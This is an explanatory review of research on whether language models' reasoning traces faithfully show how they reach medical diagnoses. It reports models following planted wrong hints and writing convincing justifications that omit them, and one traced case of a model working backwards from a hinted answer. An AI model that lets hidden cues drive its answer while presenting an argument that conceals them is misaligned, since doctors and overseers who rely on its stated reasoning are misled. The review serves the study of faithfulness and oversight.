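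A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict from its activations whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often then justified the new decision in its trace.

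A model's answer isn't always settled so early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did barely better than predictions from the input text alone until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and became almost perfectly accurate only at the end. The paper also warns that activations from late in a trace may simply contain what the model has just written. Finding "murmur" there with a probe doesn't show that the murmur influenced the diagnosis before the model mentioned it.

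The most detailed method traces how particular activations lead to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey's team gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model's written derivation included an intermediate value of 0.8, but the tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to get it. This is much stronger evidence of an unfaithful reasoning trace than the omission of the hint from the trace. However, the method is so labour-intensive that researchers have applied it to only a few examples.

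### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless other tests support it. They hold that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. Transformers, the networks behind these models, process many things in parallel and may reach one answer by several routes, so a single written chain of reasoning tends to leave some of them out.

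They worry that researchers already rely on these explanations. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of that paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that hint tests measure disclosure and that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful. Training a model to give correct answers encourages it to write down intermediate results and useful facts, but mentioning that a professor favours option B rarely helps to solve the problem.

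Their best evidence comes from traces that never mention the hint. They gave the model the original question without the hint, but with the trace it had written after seeing the hint, and measured the effect on the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the trace the model normally writes, and c_h is the trace it writes after seeing the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed the answer by changing what the models wrote. In the teacher's case, a remark about lymphoma might lead a model to emphasise her fevers and tiredness in its trace, which could then produce the wrong diagnosis.

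Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled many traces and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In this formula, n is the number of sampled traces that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. With 16 traces, one model reached almost 0.9 for the professor's hint. The measure rises with k whenever any trace mentions the hint, though Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. A doctor normally reads only one trace. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, as only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

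The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every trace is faithful, and they recommend combining traces with other tests. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not include every internal step, that it can be useful for monitoring a model, and that it may be a necessary part of the computation on hard problems. People also rationalise their decisions, but Barez and colleagues hold models to a stricter standard, partly because researchers can inspect a model's activations but not a doctor's thoughts.

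How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. An incomplete trace may be adequate for a doctor who wants a list of findings to check. But a trace that leaves out a colleague's remark can't show the doctor whether that remark swayed the model, even if every sentence in the trace helped produce the answer.

### When users see only a summary

Most of these tests require the full trace, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally withhold for their newest models, as OpenAI did with o1. Users get a summary instead, and if it doesn't mention a hint, either the trace or the summary may have left it out. Outside researchers also can't cut or corrupt the trace, and altering the summary is no substitute because the model did not use the summary to reach its answer.

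Young's results show that the text a user reads can omit much of what is in the trace. The table gives, for each, the percentage of cases in which a keyword search found the hint.

| Model | Reasoning trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |

Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged, but a brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A summary of the trace might preserve more than a final answer does, but users need the original trace to check.

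In July 2026, researchers repeated Yanda Chen's hint test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. All 30 sometimes followed wrong hints, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely acknowledged them. But the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning traces for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, so these models' acknowledgement rates are not comparable with those for R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.6's full traces may have mentioned the hints more often.

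All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because a model sometimes reached the right answer on a second attempt without needing the hint, and the test counted not mentioning the hint as unfaithful. When the researchers excluded the questions on which this could happen, the typical gap fell to 19 points.

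## What tests of medical reasoning traces have found

In one close reading of R1's medical traces, most of the reasoning looked sound. Experiments that alter the question are less reassuring, because models' explanations often omit the alteration that changed their answer. But most of these experiments used exam questions, and they tested either fairly small models or short explanations that the researchers had requested. They provide little direct evidence about the full traces of leading reasoning models.

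### Reading R1's mistakes

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested R1 on 100 MedQA questions. R1 answered 93 correctly, and the team studied its traces for the other seven. In four of those, R1 identified the patient's condition but chose the wrong treatment. For a 68-year-old man with a suddenly blocked leg artery, it chose surgery, when the expected next step was heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing.

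Another question concerned a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. R1 reached the correct diagnosis in its trace, a malformed pancreas, but then answered that the first part of the bowel had never opened. Moëll and colleagues recommend that doctors see both the trace and the answer, since this trace might have led them to the right diagnosis. This mismatch occurred in only one of 100 questions, but it shows that a model's answer need not follow from its trace.

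The team's explanation of this error is less convincing. They attribute it to anchoring bias, in which a doctor sticks to a first impression, but the model reached the right diagnosis in its trace, so it had not stuck to the wrong one. Two of their other accounts are contradictory. They fault R1 for missing inflamed blood vessels in a question whose reference answer is a blood clot. They also credit R1 with recognising a drug's side effect, then write elsewhere that it attributed the symptom to rare tumours. They do caution that finding human biases in a model's text is speculative.

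Traces for wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, against 3,648 for correct ones (P = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues suggest treating a trace of under 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable, but seven errors are too few to support that threshold. A long trace would also be weak evidence of an error. If the lengths of the correct traces followed a bell curve, about 24 of the 93 would exceed 5,000 characters. Even if all seven wrong ones did too, about three-quarters of the long traces would have led to correct answers. The most likely reason for the difference in length is that R1 writes more about questions that are hard for it.

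The team also asked GPT-4o to reason before answering the seven failed questions. A physician judged that six of its seven explanations showed proper medical reasoning. A simple prompt was therefore enough to produce text that a doctor accepts as reasoning, and doctors cannot use this kind of review to distinguish such text from the trace of a model trained to reason.

### What a reader can judge

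Doctors' reviews measure whether a trace is correct and convincing, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model that copied a colleague's diagnosis of endocarditis could write the same argument as one that had used the murmur and the dental work, and any reader would have to give both the same mark. The reasoning scores in the South African inpatient study have the same limitation.

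In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated AI answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The paper describes this experiment as including assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated other qualities, such as accuracy, logical consistency and potential harm. They saw clear differences between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rated GPT-5 best on most measures. Ten laypeople rated the three models about equally for clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. The panels were small and agreed only moderately, but their ratings suggest that patients may find it hard to judge even whether an explanation is correct.

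### Explanations of similar cases

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested whether language models approach similar patients in similar ways, as experienced doctors are thought to do. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences under three prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted each of the 750 explanations into a graph that linked findings to diagnoses. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs against the explanations and found 98.4% of their links correct.

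Graphs for similar cases were no more alike than graphs for dissimilar ones, with average similarity scores of 0.475 and 0.472. By comparison, two graphs that GPT-5.4 extracted from the same explanation scored 0.825. When two models both got a case right, their graphs were also no more alike than when both got it wrong.

This is weak evidence that the models reason inconsistently, because the score hardly measures medical content. About 89% of its value comes from the general form of the graphs, and nearly all the rest from a rule that counts two graphs as alike if both lack a certain kind of entry. The parts that do measure content compare lists of findings and diagnoses:

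overlap = items in both lists / items in either list

If one explanation cites fever, a murmur and anaemia, and another cites fever, a murmur and weight loss, they share two of four items, an overlap of 0.5. But "new heart murmur" and "mitral murmur" count as different items. Even two extractions from the same explanation overlapped by only 0.43. Explanations of similar cases overlapped by 0.0021 and those of dissimilar cases by 0.0006. Similar cases therefore shared slightly more content, but far less than one would expect from a doctor following a standard approach.

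The cases also may not have been similar enough to call for consistent reasoning. Patel grouped them mainly by organ system, and two patients with rare lung diseases may need quite different reasoning. No doctors explained the same cases, so nobody knows how an expert would score for consistency. Patel accepts that the result does not prove the models lack an underlying structure. Even perfect consistency would not show that the explanations were faithful, since a model could write the same standard argument every time, however it had reached its answer.

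### Redacting the findings a model cites

Afolabi's team also tested the three models by altering 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. In a separate experiment, a line at the end of the question presented a wrong answer as correct. The table gives the results of both experiments as percentages.

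| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, original questions | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Correct, one finding redacted | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Wrong hints followed | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

Only about one in ten redactions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models produced many of their reasons after settling on an answer. But the redactions removed words from the question, not steps from the reasoning, and most exam questions contain more evidence than is needed to answer them.

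In the researchers' example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. When the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. A doctor would make the same diagnosis with or without the redacted words, and would still be right to list the infections as a reason. The experiment shows that a single quoted phrase is rarely essential, but not that the model ignored it.

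The team also concludes, against its own figures, that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them. Redaction spoiled 5% of GPT-5's correct answers and fixed 31% of its wrong ones. But GPT-5 had 92 correct answers and only eight wrong ones, so it lost about 4.6 points and gained about 2.5, a net loss of two points that matches the fall from 92% to 90%. The same calculation for Claude supports the eight-point fall in the table, not the one-point fall in the paper's text.

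### Wrong hints in medical questions

The hint experiment is stronger evidence, because the hints clearly changed the answers. When the added hint named a wrong option, accuracy fell to 26% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in any of GPT-5's or Gemini's explanations. A reader would have seen only a medical argument for the wrong answer.

Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51 of its 100 explanations, but it followed the hint about as often when it mentioned it (41 of 51) as when it did not (39 of 49). Claude never mentioned the hint when it was right, which fits the wider pattern of models acknowledging wrong hints more often than right ones.

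These explanations were part of each model's answer, for which the prompt specified two to four sentences in a fixed format, and were not reasoning traces. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally produce a hidden reasoning trace before answering, and the hint may have been mentioned there. Claude Opus 4.1 probably produced no trace, because the team used default settings. The result therefore applies to the short justification that a doctor would read, which can omit the main reason for the answer.

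The models did not follow every kind of cue. In a further experiment, the prompt began with three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B. On questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had almost no effect, so there was nothing to disclose. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 had often followed a similar pattern in 2023, though on different questions.

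Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, used hints on a larger scale. They wrote seven kinds of misleading hint, including an appeal to clinical guidelines, a suggestion from the user and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. They added these to 1,804 medical questions and tested seven models, among them o4-mini, GPT-4o and several open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The benchmark gives each model a faithfulness score, which works out as:

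faithfulness score = share of hints followed × share of those that the model acknowledges

This formula rewards a model for following misleading hints. A model that follows 10% of hints and acknowledges all of those scores 0.10, while one that follows 60% and acknowledges half of those scores 0.30. A model that never follows a hint scores zero. The share of followed hints that the model acknowledges would be a better measure on its own.

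Ji and colleagues combine this score with resistance to hints into a safety score, then plot safety against accuracy. They report a universal trade-off because no model was above the diagonal. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81° against the ideal 45°. But a point below the diagonal means only that a model's safety score is lower than its accuracy, and the flaw in the faithfulness formula lowers the safety scores of the models that resist hints best. The result is therefore not good evidence that making a model more accurate makes its stated reasoning less faithful.

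### Editing the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 364,000 generated answers from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a symptom, or reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute". Their main measure, the decoupling rate, is the share of edits that the new explanation did not mention and that did not change the answer.

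In one example, the original question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a short illness in people who climb too fast. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", so that the question was about a long-term disease of people who live at high altitude. Llama wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment of the acute form, and chose acetazolamide again.

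That explanation is wrong because it concerns a disease that the question no longer mentions. The answer may still be the best of the four options, since researchers have also tried acetazolamide for the chronic form. A doctor would notice the mismatch only by reading the explanation carefully.

The decoupling rate was 72.9% across the 11 open models. This figure excludes the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had not saved their explanations. The table shows the percentage of edits with each outcome for Llama 3.1 and for two reasoning models built on it, HuatuoGPT-o1 and one of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

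| Outcome of the edit | Llama 3.1 | HuatuoGPT-o1 | R1 imitator | All 11 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned, same answer | 71.9 | 79.5 | 50.9 | 72.9 |
| Not mentioned, new answer | 11.5 | 16.2 | 35.8 | 16.6 |
| Mentioned, same answer | 12.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Mentioned, new answer | 3.7 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The R1 imitator's decoupling rate was lower than Llama's, at 51%, because its answers changed far more often without any mention of the edit. This doesn't show an improvement, since it mentioned edits slightly less often than Llama did. HuatuoGPT-o1's rate depends on the scoring method. The figures in the table come from a search for the edited words. When a language model instead judged whether the explanation had used the edit, HuatuoGPT-o1's rate fell to 70.9% and Llama's rose to 77.7%, while the overall rate barely changed, at 74.3%. The comparison therefore provides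 no clear evidence that reasoning training made these explanations more or less faithful.

### When an unchanged answer is right

A high decoupling rate does not show that the explanations are unfaithful, because keeping the original answer to an edited question was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither judged that the correct answer had clearly changed. That figure includes questions they found ambiguous, and both were confident that the answer was the same for only 60.4%.

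Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation should still mention the new detail. That is too strict when the detail makes no difference. If they had changed the retired teacher's age from 61 to 75, a doctor would still diagnose endocarditis from the murmur, dental work and blood cultures, and might well not mention her age, but the test would count that omission as decoupling. Many of the edits also produced odd questions, such as one in which a patient "does not present with" the complaint that the rest of the text describes. One clinician considered 27% of the edited questions invalid, and the other considered 6% invalid.

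About a fifth of the answers did change, and in 85% of these the explanation did not mention the edit that had apparently caused the change. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because the models always chose the most likely next token, but a trivial change of wording can still alter the answer when two options are almost equally likely. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten would be harmful. In one, the patient had signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model switched to a non-urgent answer after a change to the patient's age or sex. Readers could miss a dangerous bias if the explanation leaves out the effect of such a change.

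The team also argues that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning that it does not cause the answer, because corrupting it hardly affected accuracy. The median change across the 14 models was about zero. But the models could still read the whole question and solve it again. Some of the corruptions were also very mild, such as altering a number or inserting a harmless remark about the order of operations.

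Asking for step-by-step reasoning also brought no benefit over asking for a direct answer in the nine open models without reasoning training (median difference −0.4 points). This fits earlier evidence that models depend least on written reasoning when they can answer without it, as they often can on exam questions that test recall. The result may not apply to a hard diagnosis with conflicting findings.

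Xu and colleagues distinguish decorative explanations from unfaithful ones. An explanation can have no effect on the answer and still describe correctly how the model reached it, and it can help a doctor check the answer whether or not that description is correct. They are less cautious in concluding that reasoning training does not make traces more faithful, since they measured explanations from only two reasoning models, each with 8 billion parameters. One of these only imitates R1, and the full R1 might behave quite differently.

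### Diagnoses stated before the reasoning ends

Traces can also show when a model first settles on a diagnosis. In the *MamaReason* experiment, most traces that ran out of tokens already contained the diagnosis the model gave when it had to finish. This happened in 67 of 94 such traces from the version with reinforcement learning and 58 of 93 from the version trained only on worked examples. The researchers' program found these diagnoses by searching for explicit choices such as "Let's stick with vasa previa" (a complication of pregnancy).

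The model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes settled on a diagnosis early. In 91 of the 434 cases, it chose the same diagnosis at least twice, typically for the second time about 1,270 tokens into a trace that could run to 3,000. That diagnosis matched the final answer in 84 of the 91. Much of the later text did not change the diagnosis, so a doctor who took the length of that text as a sign that the model was still deliberating might be mistaken.

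The later text still helped, however. When the researchers accepted a diagnosis as soon as the model had chosen it twice, the model got both cases right in 56.2% of pairs. Waiting for the last diagnosis in the trace raised this to 59.4%, and making the model finish raised it to 63.6%. In one unfinished trace, the model wrote "Let's go with Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis", a joint disease, but when made to finish, it correctly answered osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

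This experiment analysed saved text without altering it, so it cannot show what caused any answer. A model that repeats its diagnosis may be checking it against further findings or producing filler. It may also have reached the diagnosis before writing it down, as probes suggested R1 did on questions that mostly required recall.

### Inside one diagnosis

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 used the same method on several short medical cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general model, and in these tests it answered immediately and explained its answer afterwards. In the main case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances.

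The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that causes high blood pressure, but the researchers found features inside the model that represented it. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Features for pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by features for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a plausible alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked about poor appetite instead, which would suggest a bile duct problem.

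The model wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. Although it wrote this after giving its answer, it correctly named the diagnosis that had led to the question. An explanation written after the fact can therefore be at least partly faithful. But this explanation omitted the fact that pregnancy had counted for much more than the liver tests.

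Another of their cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man was tired and breathless and had swollen ankles, and the model's question was about chest pain. Its stated reason was that chest pain would change both the likely diagnosis and the urgency. Inside the model, the researchers found features for heart failure and for a heart attack or angina, but the man's listed symptoms contributed little to the heart attack and angina features. They could not tell whether the model had weighed the two conditions against each other, as its explanation implied, or had considered the danger at all.

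These few examples show that a language model can form an intermediate diagnosis and use it, rather than going straight from symptoms to a memorised reply, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers describe their diagrams as partial accounts, and the cases were much simpler than a CPC or a real hospital record.

### What a doctor can infer from a trace

A doctor can treat a trace as a list of claims to check, even if it doesn't faithfully reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. If the trace includes the claim that the retired teacher has no heart murmur, but her record shows one, the diagnosis needs another look. If it includes dental work two weeks before her fever, the doctor can confirm the dates and consider what they mean.

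When the trace and the answer give different diagnoses, the doctor should also reconsider both, because neither can be assumed to be more reliable. R1's trace for the vomiting baby contained the right diagnosis, while the unfinished trace in the osteosarcoma case contained the wrong one.

The trace cannot show how much each finding contributed to the diagnosis. It may include a paragraph about the murmur even if the murmur did not decide the diagnosis, and the teacher's age or sex may have had an effect even if the trace never mentions them. The trace also cannot show that the model reached its diagnosis independently. If a colleague has already typed "probably lymphoma" in the notes, the model may be following that suggestion rather than giving a second opinion, even if it argues persuasively for lymphoma.

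The doctor could test this by deleting the remark and asking again in a new conversation, preferably several times because answers vary. If the model now consistently diagnoses endocarditis, the remark was influencing its answer, whatever the trace contained. If it still diagnoses lymphoma, the rest of the record was enough to produce that diagnosis, which may still be wrong. This check requires only the model's answers, so it also works with products that summarise or hide the trace.
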